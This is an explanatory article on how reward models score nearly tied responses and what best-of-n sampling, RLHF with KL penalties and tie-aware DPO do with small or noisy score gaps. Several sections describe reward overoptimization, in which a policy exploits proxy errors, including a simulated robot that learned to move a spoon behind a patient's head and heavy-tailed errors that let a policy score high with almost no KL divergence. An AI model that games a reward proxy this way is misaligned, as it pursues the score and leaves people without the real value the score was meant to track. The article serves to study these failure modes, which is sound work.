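# Strong Optimization of Tiny or Noisy Preference Differences

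## What does it mean to optimize over a tiny preference difference?

Developers train most chat assistants partly on human preferences. People, or other AI models, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The developer then changes the assistant, or filters its output, to raise that score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Even when two responses are about equally good, the reward model gives them different scores, and a procedure that maximizes the score favors the higher-scoring one, however small the difference.

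Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A recommends white vinegar and answer B recommends citric acid. Both methods work and both explanations are clear, though A is one sentence longer. The user wouldn't care which answer they got, but the reward model scores A at 1.34 and B at 1.32, a difference of 0.02.

### From comparisons to scores

What the 0.02 means depends on how the reward model learned to score. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

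P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 88%, while a gap of 0.02 raises it only to 50.5%. The kettle scores, which differ by 0.02, therefore predict that about 505 of 1,000 people would choose the vinegar answer and 495 the citric acid one.

The developer fits the scores by adjusting the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the whole dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out this procedure step by step. On a close pair, the loss is nearly the same whichever answer the labeller chose. It is 0.693 if the reward model scores the answers equally. If the model puts A ahead by 0.02, the loss is 0.683 when the labeller chose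 A and 0.703 when the labeller chose B, so one label gives very little reason to score either answer higher.

More labels on the same pair would help, but it would take about 40,000 to put a true 50.5% preference two standard errors above an even split. Preference datasets have far fewer labels per pair. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, built a dataset of 300,000 comparisons by pairing off 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, so that no response appeared in more than one pair. The kettle gap is therefore mostly an extrapolation from comparisons of other responses.

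Adding 100 to both scores would change no prediction, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Aouad and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry formula with an explicit noise scale that divides the gap. At a scale of 1 the kettle gap means 50.5%, but at a scale of 0.01 it would mean 88%. Even as an extrapolation, then, the 50.5% figure holds only for a reward model whose scores match real frequencies of choice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran into this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and labelled whichever response it scored higher as preferred, however small the margin. These labels don't record how close a pair was, and the team had to rescale the resulting scores afterwards.

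### Two ways to push the score up

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the assistant unchanged. The developer draws n responses from the assistant, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query, often run related techniques.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works through a two-answer example that fits the kettle case. If the assistant produces A and B with equal probability, best-of-n picks B only when all n draws are B, so A wins with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. That is 75% for two draws and 99.9% for ten. A lead of 0.02 gives the same result as a lead of 2, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

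Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this can end in gibberish that scores well; Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before optimization:

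objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model under training, π_ref is the reference policy, and β, the KL coefficient, is the weight of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimization. KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of each response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

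Suppose again that the reference policy gives A and B half the probability each. Moving to 60–40 in favour of A raises the average reward by 0.002 and the KL divergence by 0.020 nats, so the move improves the penalized objective if β is below about 0.1. If the reward gap were 2 instead of 0.02, the same move would improve the objective at any β below about 10. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty responds to the size of a gap, and how far it shifts the policy for a small gap depends on β.

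KL divergence is also the common measure of optimization pressure. For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In the two-answer example, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to correct when each response is so improbable that it is seldom drawn twice, as one would expect with long answers.

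The measure works less well for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to reach overoptimization, the point past which the reward model's score keeps rising while true value stalls or falls. They advise against using KL to compare the two. Changes to the model that are unrelated to reward still add to the divergence, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour considerably while adding little. In the kettle example, going from an even choice between A and B to never producing B adds at most 0.69 nats.

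KL divergence is still used as a measure within a single method. Aouad and colleagues limit it to a budget K instead of penalizing it. They prove, for a simplified model in which the values of responses are independent draws from a bell curve, that the gain in true value grows no faster than the square root of K. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, increasing it further does not raise this upper bound, because the optimizer has already used all the information it can get from the preference data.

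### Equal, nearly equal, or not comparable

The score the optimizer receives is a proxy for true value, meaning how good a response really is, and every proxy has some error. A near-tie is a pair whose true values differ by less than the typical error of the score. The kettle answers are clearly a near-tie. A small gap between scores suggests a near-tie but cannot establish one, because error can produce similar scores for two responses whose true values are far apart.

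The error can be noise, which favours no particular kind of response, or bias, which consistently favours responses with some feature, such as length or agreement with the user. One could tell them apart in the kettle case by retraining the reward model many times on fresh labels. If A scored higher in some runs and B in others, the 0.02 difference would be noise. If A scored higher nearly every time, and longer answers also scored higher on other prompts where the extra length added nothing, a bias towards length would be the more likely explanation.

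People's preferences can also be close for different reasons, which comparison data can hide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with a runaway trolley. A person asked whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, because they have no reason to favour either. Asked whether it should spare their mother or a thousand strangers, the same person has strong reasons on both sides and may be unable to decide. A forced choice could produce an even split in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model reduces both to a small score difference plus noise.

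A preference difference can also be real but too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker will call every neighbouring pair equally good. The same drinker may still clearly prefer the first cup to the last, because the unnoticed differences add up. A labeller who reports a tie may likewise be missing a small but real difference.

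People also face options they cannot rank at all. Lambert prints two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A brisk one tells them to practise and stop overthinking, and a warm one suggests a single run-through and some rest. A reader might find neither better but still hesitate to call them equal, because they are good in different ways. Philosophers test for this with the small improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains using Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Likewise, improving one phrase in the brisk reply need not make it better than the warm one.

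As the coffee example shows, the test needs a fairly large improvement to be reliable. If the brisk reply was imperceptibly worse, a modest improvement might make it imperceptibly better, and the reader would have no preference either time even if the replies were comparable. Philosophers also disagree about what the test reveals. Some, including John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Others hold that the options do have a ranking but that we don't know enough to find it. Whichever view is right, a reward model has the same practical problem. It gives each response a single number, so if two responses score equally, any increase in one score puts that response ahead.

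Ordinary labels cannot show which case one is dealing with, however many are collected. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an even split in anonymous forced choices fits at least three situations equally well: every labeller answers at random, half the labellers firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or every labeller would have declined to choose if the form had allowed it.

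Asking the same person twice helps distinguish firm preferences from random answers. Firm supporters of A or B repeat their choice, while people answering at random contradict themselves half the time. An option to abstain then separates random answers from the ties and refusals that a forced choice hides. Saravanan and colleagues, however, count ties, refusals and incomparable options as one response. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proposes recording indifference and incomparability separately, and cites a 2022 finding that people who may defer a choice choose more consistently than people who must pick.

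Most preference data offer no such options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that this makes the current procedure "flawed from the start". That is too sweeping for the kettle example, because a forced choice between equals doesn't harm anyone's values. It is more convincing for the two replies to the panicking speaker, where the scores settle a question the labellers had left open.

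### The objection that it costs almost nothing

One obvious reason not to worry about optimizing over tiny differences is that the closer two options are, the less the choice between them matters, even though it is harder to make. In a near-tie, the true values differ by definition by less than the score's typical error, so an optimizer that picks the wrong response loses less than that error. In the kettle case it loses nothing. A developer who bought 40,000 labels to find out whether vinegar deserves its 0.02 would be wasting money, and on this view an optimizer that resolves near-ties by noise does no worse than a person who tosses a coin.

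The arithmetic is right for a single choice between responses whose true values are close. The objection fails if the score omits something that matters, because responses with nearly equal scores may then differ widely in value. It also fails if the same small error decides many cases in the same direction, or if the variety lost when A always wins was itself valuable.

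## How reliable are learned rewards on close comparisons?

People often declare a tie when they are allowed to, which suggests that close pairs are common enough for errors on them to matter. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes and found a median tie rate of 11.4%. Among closely matched models, where the stronger one won at most 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, instead counted every vote in a published set of Arena conversations and found that 29.4% were ties.

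AI labellers also produce ties. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains 383,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 rated for helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities. Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of the pairs. In a version of the dataset that marks one response in each pair as preferred, 12.1% of the pairs still had identical scores. In one such pair, both responses to a question about Ninette de Valois's career say that she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave both 8.5, but the dataset lists the first as preferred.

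These counts leave out near-ties. Two answers rated 8.5 and 8.25 may be as hard to tell apart as two with the same rating, and an Arena voter who sees no real difference may still pick one.

### What it costs to resolve a near-tie

In principle, more labels would show which of two close answers people prefer. Lee gives the standard formula for the number of independent judgements this takes:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

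Here δ is the distance between the true preference and an even split. z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance (a 5% chance of detecting a preference when there is none), and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real one). For a 51% preference, δ is 0.01 and n is about 19,600. Lee's calculations use 90% power, which requires a larger n.

| True preference | Judgements at 80% power | Judgements at 90% power |
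|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 78,500 | 105,000 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

The first row is the kettle example. A study with the 40,000 labels mentioned earlier would detect that preference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly twice as many labels.

The judgements must also be independent. An ambiguous instruction might bias every labeller towards the longer answer, and extra labels would then mostly repeat that bias. Lee calculates that if n₀ independent judgements would be enough, judgements with a correlation of ρ require n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ). The denominator falls to zero once ρ reaches 1/n₀, and from that point no number of labels is enough. For a 51% preference, that correlation is only 0.00005. Lee found negligible correlation in the Arena data, but almost every vote on a given pair of models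 in that data concerned a different prompt. The correlation might well be higher among twenty thousand people judging the same two answers.

Finding the prompts on which two models differ most and concentrating the labels there doesn't help much either. Lee proves that when the difference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, any such scheme improves on labelling each kind in proportion to its frequency by at most a constant factor. Replaying the Arena votes under a two-stage scheme of this sort showed no gain on average.

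Real comparisons are often close enough for these numbers to matter. Of the 34 well-sampled pairs of Arena models, six were within ten percentage points of an even split, and a typical one of those six needed about 500 decisive votes for 90% power. Lee reports a similar share of close comparisons for generated images (14%) and a larger share for code (41%), but those datasets include comparisons with as few as ten votes. An estimate from ten votes has a standard error of about 16 points, so chance moves many comparisons into or out of the close group.

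An Arena comparison at least pools hundreds of votes on the same two models. A reward model scores individual answers, and its training data may contain only one label for each pair of answers.

### How a single label becomes a large gap

When annotators must choose between two options, a random pick and a firm preference produce the same label. What the reward model learns from a pair depends on how many labels it has.

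Suppose first that the two scores can move freely. The Bradley–Terry gap that best fits the labels is then the logarithm of the ratio of votes, so a three-to-one split gives a gap of 1.1. When all the labels agree, as they always do when there is only one, no finite gap fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. It is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

The same thing happens in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the following quantity as the reward gap:

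μ = β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

It then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss for that gap. Guo and colleagues point out that the resulting update's weight, β/(1 + exp(μ)), is always positive. If A is labeled the better answer, every update raises A's probability relative to B's, even when the two answers are equally good and the model already treats them equally.

Several things keep a real reward model's score gaps from growing without limit. The same parameters score every response, so the model can't widen one gap without affecting others, and random labels on similar pairs push the gaps in opposite directions. Developers also stop training after a limited number of passes through the data, and some penalize large scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), for example, includes a term for the squared score in its training loss. If two scores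 could otherwise move freely and the penalty were the average of their squares, a pair with one label would settle at a gap of about 0.67, which is more than thirty times the kettle gap and gives a predicted preference of 66%.

Forced choice can understate preferences as well as exaggerate them. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) studied labellers who would call some pairs ties if they could and who flip a coin when they can't. They proved that, with unlimited labels, Bradley–Terry fits a reward gap that has the right sign but is too small, because the coin flips average out and dilute the real preferences. In one of their settings, a true gap of 2 would come out as about 1.3. When each pair has only one label, a coin flip is recorded as a preference, and only labels on similar pairs can correct it.

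### How error depends on the size of the gap

Retraining the same reward model shows how large the leftover noise can be. Liu and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. In one example, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The gap between the two replies' scores averaged 0.0027 across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the gap between the kettle answers averaged 0.02 with the same standard deviation and followed a bell curve, the vinegar answer would score higher in about 54% of retrained models.

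Those few examples were chosen because their gaps were small. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured error across the whole range of gaps, though for speech rather than text. Listeners rated the quality of recordings, and the average rating served as the true value. Reward models then had to pick the better of two recordings with different averages. The most accurate model, which gives each recording a single score and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, was right on 80% of all pairs.

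They then sorted the pairs in each dataset by the difference in rating and split them into groups of equal size. Among the closest pairs, even the best model was wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Error rates fell steeply as the difference grew. Another type of model, which writes out a comparison before scoring, was right on only 57% to 63% of pairs rated within half a point of each other, on the three datasets for which Cao and colleagues give figures.

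Some of this error comes from noise in the listeners' ratings. Each recording's average is based on a limited number of ratings, so on the closest pairs the worse recording sometimes gets the higher average, and a model that judged quality perfectly would be counted as wrong. The 40% figure therefore overstates how often the model misjudges quality, although it is a fair measure of how well the model's score agrees with the next set of human ratings.

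The best evidence for text comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether automatic scores can recognize when several different answers to an open-ended request are about equally good. Most preference datasets have too few labels per answer to tell, so the researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 answers per prompt, across 50 prompts, and 25 judgements on each of ten pairs of answers per prompt. They compared the human averages with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was the probability the model assigned to the answer.

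Jiang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on answers of similar quality. They removed single answers with unusually high or low ratings and kept the pairs that the most annotators had called similar. The correlation between automatic and human scores fell substantially in both cases, and it also fell for answers on which the annotators disagreed. The team concludes that reward models give diverging scores to answers that people like equally well, and that this leads assistants trained on these models to overvalue one answer.

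If every score has an error of about the same size, narrowing the range of true quality lowers the correlation, so a lower correlation doesn't show that the models make bigger mistakes on similar answers. Errors of the same size can still mislead an optimizer, because an error too small to change the order of a good answer and a bad one can reverse the order of two good ones.

### Does accuracy on held-out pairs predict the result?

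Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. If a fifth of these comparisons are ties that labellers settled by coin flip, even a perfect reward model will score only 90%. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards, so a model that scores the right answer 0.02 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 20 higher.

Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, the team optimized an assistant and calculated its gain as a fraction of the gain that the same procedure achieved with the gold model.

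Accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and at 0.64 under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that the team ran without a KL penalty. Squaring these correlations suggests that accuracy accounts for a little over half of the variation under best-of-n sampling and about two-fifths under PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce assistants of quite different quality.

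For best-of-n, accuracy best predicted the outcome when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, it did so when the test compared top answers with middling ones, probably because PPO pushes the assistant further, to where all the candidates are good. A test made up of easy pairs would miss the distinctions that strong optimization depends on. Since the ten models differed only in how many labels Wen and colleagues had flipped at random, the experiment tests the effect of noise and provides little evidence about a bias that all reward models share.

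An older experiment found a much wider gap between how accurately learned rewards ranked pairs and how well robots trained on them performed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for three simulated robots from about 52,000 comparisons each. The comparisons came from a known true reward, so the team could check the results exactly. The learned rewards ranked new pairs correctly 93% to 98% of the time. But a robot arm trained on the learned reward to reach for a target succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. For a robot trained to scratch an itch, the success rates were about 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true one.

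The third robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth, and its reward shows how this can happen. In the training data the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favor a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. Both measures rank the training examples in almost the same order. But the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the patient's head, so the score keeps rising, and through reinforcement learning the robot learned to move the spoon there.

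Tien and colleagues then added noise to the labels. One simulated labeller chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it made most of its mistakes on close pairs. The reward model trained on its labels was at least as accurate on test data as one trained on perfectly consistent labels, but the resulting robots did far worse. By one measure of the distance between reward functions, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the situations that the robots reached after optimization.

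Chat assistants may not fail as badly as the robots did. A robot that can spin its arm at any speed can move further from the training data than a chat assistant under a strong KL penalty, and best-of-n can only choose among answers that the reference policy already gives. But the experiment shows that a policy can fail even when the learned reward is 99.5% accurate. Adding a penalty for moving away from the training data made performance worse, because it gave the optimizer another term to exploit.

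### Training with ties and margins

The most direct remedy is to let labellers report a tie and to use a statistical model that has a place for it. Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both adopt an extension of Bradley–Terry that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A preferred) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + θ exp(rB))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) exp(rA) exp(rB) / [(exp(rA) + θ exp(rB)) × (θ exp(rA) + exp(rB))]

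The parameter θ controls how readily people call a tie. At θ = 1, ties never occur and the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. For two equal scores, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). Guo and colleagues set α, the logarithm of θ, to 0.5 in their main experiments. With that setting, the kettle answers would have a 38.2% chance of a vote for A, 37.3% for B and 24.5% for a tie.

If a labeller marks A and B as a tie, the best-fitting gap between them under this model is exactly zero. If the model being trained scores A higher, the next update lowers A relative to B, and if the scores are equal, there is no update. Training therefore no longer widens the gap endlessly, at least for pairs with the right label.

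TODO, the method of Guo and colleagues, applies this idea to DPO. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on samples of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which ties made up 0% to 30% of the pairs. The smaller model's results suggest that TODO mostly prevents the harm done when DPO treats ties as preferences. When ties made up 20% of the data, DPO's accuracy on clear test pairs fell from 76.4% to 75.0%, while TODO's was 76.4%. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a GPT-4 model grades out of ten, DPO's score fell from 5.94 to 5.55, while TODO scored 5.96. Discarding the ties and using DPO would have worked about as well.

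The results on human votes from Chatbot Arena are more encouraging. TODO trained on data with 17% ties reached an accuracy of 78.5% and an MT-Bench score of 5.83, compared with 77.5% and 5.50 for DPO trained without ties. These differences are small, and DPO's MT-Bench score also rose, to 5.71, when its training data included ties. The accuracy tests contained only pairs with a clear winner, so they don't show whether TODO gives equally good answers equal scores.

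Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties, so they asked two open-source models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to mark ties in HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 pairs. Llama marked 847 pairs (about 0.5%) and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2%), a fourfold difference. Both rates are far below those of Arena voters. So few ties would have had little effect on training, so the team built smaller datasets with a higher share of them. The tie-aware version of DPO won more often against ordinary DPO as that share rose, and it was clearly ahead when the data consisted entirely of ties. However, ordinary DPO was trained on the same ties as if they were preferences, so it is again unclear whether the tie-aware version is better than leaving the ties out.

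The two teams also disagree about θ. Liu and colleagues got their best results at θ = 5 (an α of about 1.6), which implies that people call two-thirds of equal pairs a tie. When Guo and colleagues tried an α of 1.2, training broke down on three of their four datasets. In practice, θ seems to be a setting that developers tune rather than an estimate of how people behave.

A tie-aware loss can make a model learn labelling noise faster when near-ties are not labelled as ties. For a pair with a preferred answer, the loss is −log σ(μ − α), where μ is the reward gap and σ is the function that turns a gap into a Bradley–Terry probability. The α acts as a margin, so the preferred answer has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes training less sensitive to noise. But at a gap of zero, an α of 0.5 raises the size of the gradient on the gap from 0.50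 to 0.62, so the model learns the labelled preference faster even if the labeller chose at random.

Other losses make the margin depend on the strength of the preference. DPO with an offset subtracts a larger margin when the two answers' ratings are further apart, and Llama 2's developers used an adaptive margin for their reward models in 2023. A near-tie then gets a margin close to zero, so it counts for less relative to other pairs. Even with no margin, though, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing the two answers' rewards apart, however large the gap already is.

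Cao and colleagues tried to adapt to the gap differently. They trained some of their speech models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct judgement plus a second term that depends on d, the rating difference scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This term is ½(1 + cos πd) for a correct judgement and ½(−1 + cos πd) for a wrong one. From the closest pairs to the widest, it falls from 1 to 0 for correct judgements and from 0 to −1 for wrong ones. In the examples they report, accuracy on pairs rated within half a point of each other rose by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

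The new term probably did not cause this. The difference between a right and a wrong judgement is 1 whatever the value of d, and both training methods compare each judgement only with others on the same pair. The term should therefore not change the weight of close pairs.

A loss from another field does limit the gap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, train models to plan routes and pack knapsacks, where a computer can calculate the exact value of every solution. Their loss counts each pair in both directions, as though one voter had preferred each solution, and then gives the better solution extra weight in proportion to its lead:

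weight of the better solution = 1 + λ × (lead / average lead)

The weight of the worse solution stays at 1. If the model could fit each pair freely, the log-odds in favour of the better solution would settle at the logarithm of the better solution's weight. With λ = 1, that is 0.69 for an average lead and 0.01 for a lead one-hundredth as large, so the model would have almost no preference between nearly tied solutions. Zhang and colleagues report that weighted comparisons gave better solutions than unweighted ones on all four types of problem they tried. Written answers have no exact values, so the weights would have to come from human ratings or another reward model, and these may favour the wrong answer when the two are close.

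## What does best-of-n select when the candidates are nearly equal?

Best-of-n sampling favours responses whose scores happen to be too high. The closer the candidates are in true value, the more these scoring errors decide the winner. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, they showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased.

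*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With ten options it is 1.54 too high. They call equal true values "the worst possible case" in one sense, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. In a later correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave these figures for three options with evenly spaced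 true values:

| Spacing of true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article understated the disappointment at a spacing of 1, reporting it as 0.22, so the curse fades more slowly than that figure suggested.

Disappointment is how far the result falls short of its estimate, while loss is how far it falls short of the best available option. With two options and the same kind of error, picking the higher estimate produces the most disappointment at an exact tie, where the average loss is zero. The average loss peaks at 0.24 standard deviations of the error when the true values are about one standard deviation apart, then shrinks at larger gaps because mistakes become rare.

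### How much of the winner's lead is real

The same reasoning gives a formula for best-of-n. Suppose a response's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, with standard deviation s for the true values and e for the errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). Let m be the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for four draws and 2.51 for a hundred. Compared with an average response, the winner's score is higher by

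rise in score = m√(s² + e²)

Only part of that lead reflects true value. Gao and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the expected share is s²/(s² + e²), the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true value. Multiplying the two expressions gives

rise in true value = m × s²/√(s² + e²)

For a hundred draws and an error of e = 1, the results are:

| Spread of true values (s) | Rise in score | Rise in true value | Rise with a perfect score |
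|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

When the true values vary as much as the errors, half of the apparent gain is real. When they vary a tenth as much, only 1% is real, although the winner's score is still high. In the second case, drawing 10,000 responses instead of 100 would raise the true gain only from 0.025 to 0.038.

The last column shows that best-of-n in the second row achieves a tenth of the gain that a perfect score would allow. In general, this fraction is s/√(s² + e²), which is the correlation between score and true value among responses to the same prompt.

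*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both quantities on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and a reference score supplied with the dataset stood in for true value. The two scores correlated at 0.47 across the whole dataset, but most of that agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27, and picking the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random pick, compared with the 27% that the formula predicts.

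The judge used only about 20 different scores, so it tied 67% of the pairs, and a random draw settled ties for the highest score. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, it rarely declared a tie, and its accuracy ranged from 66% on pairs with a small gap in reference score to 94% on pairs with a large one. The judge could therefore detect some of the differences between responses it had scored equally.

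The formula also applies to AI systems that improve their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite an instruction four ways at a time, test the rewrites on a small set of questions, and keep the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored every version on 600 other questions to estimate its true quality. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the task and model. Across nine settings and several test sizes, the bell-curve formula predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points. It overestimated the share where a few disastrous rewrites stretched the distribution.

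In this version of the formula, e covers only the part of the error that differs between candidates. An error that raises every candidate's score equally can't change which one wins. For example, if a reward model overrates all answers to a certain prompt by the same amount, best-of-n still selects the same answer.

### Noise wastes selection but does not reverse it

If the errors are independent of true value, best-of-n does at least as well on average as a random draw. Raising a response's true value without changing its error never lowers its chance of being selected, so selection cannot favour worse responses. When s is zero, best-of-n does no better than a random draw and takes more computation.

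A random draw may be the wrong standard, however. Hu and Tang's models had to beat an instruction that earlier rounds had already improved, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than that instruction. A rewrite that is worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error will still appear better 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about half a standard deviation. Hu and Tang prove that a loop which keeps accepting such rewrites on fresh test questions gets steadily worse, even though each step shows a measured gain. Their early runs showed this kind of decline, but their preregistered runs did not. The exaggeration did persist, and the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 questions than on the held-out ones, and 1 to 5 points higher when the reused set had 256.

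Noise makes stronger best-of-n selection harmful only if it has certain properties. It may occasionally produce enormous errors, vary in size with the quality of the response, or grow as selection reaches responses unlike those in the training data. A consistent bias can also do harm, because selection accumulates its effect across many prompts.

### Occasional enormous errors

The bell curve is light-tailed, which means the chance of an extreme value falls at least as fast as some exponential curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that chance falls more slowly than any exponential, so an error many times the usual size is rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. Insurance claims and stock-market returns are standard examples of heavy-tailed distributions.

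*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an optimizer that accepts only responses scoring above a rising threshold. In both of the paper's main cases, error and true value are independent. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted responses grows without bound. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavy enough compared with that of true value, the average falls back to where it started.

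When quality and error both follow bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly good response with a fairly large error, since reaching that score through quality or error alone would take an extraordinarily rare value. When errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an ordinary response with one enormous error. Mild selection can still help with heavy-tailed errors, but stronger selection eventually loses what mild selection gained. This loss is small among near-ties, since an average response was almost as good as the best one.

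A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance that the reference policy produces a response scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy could score above 1,000 on one response in a thousand and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, scoring above 1,000 that often would require about 500 nats, and raising the average by 1.5 would require at least 1.1 or so. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have heavy tails, as in the first example, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence. Such a policy may be no better than the reference policy, though training won't necessarily find it.

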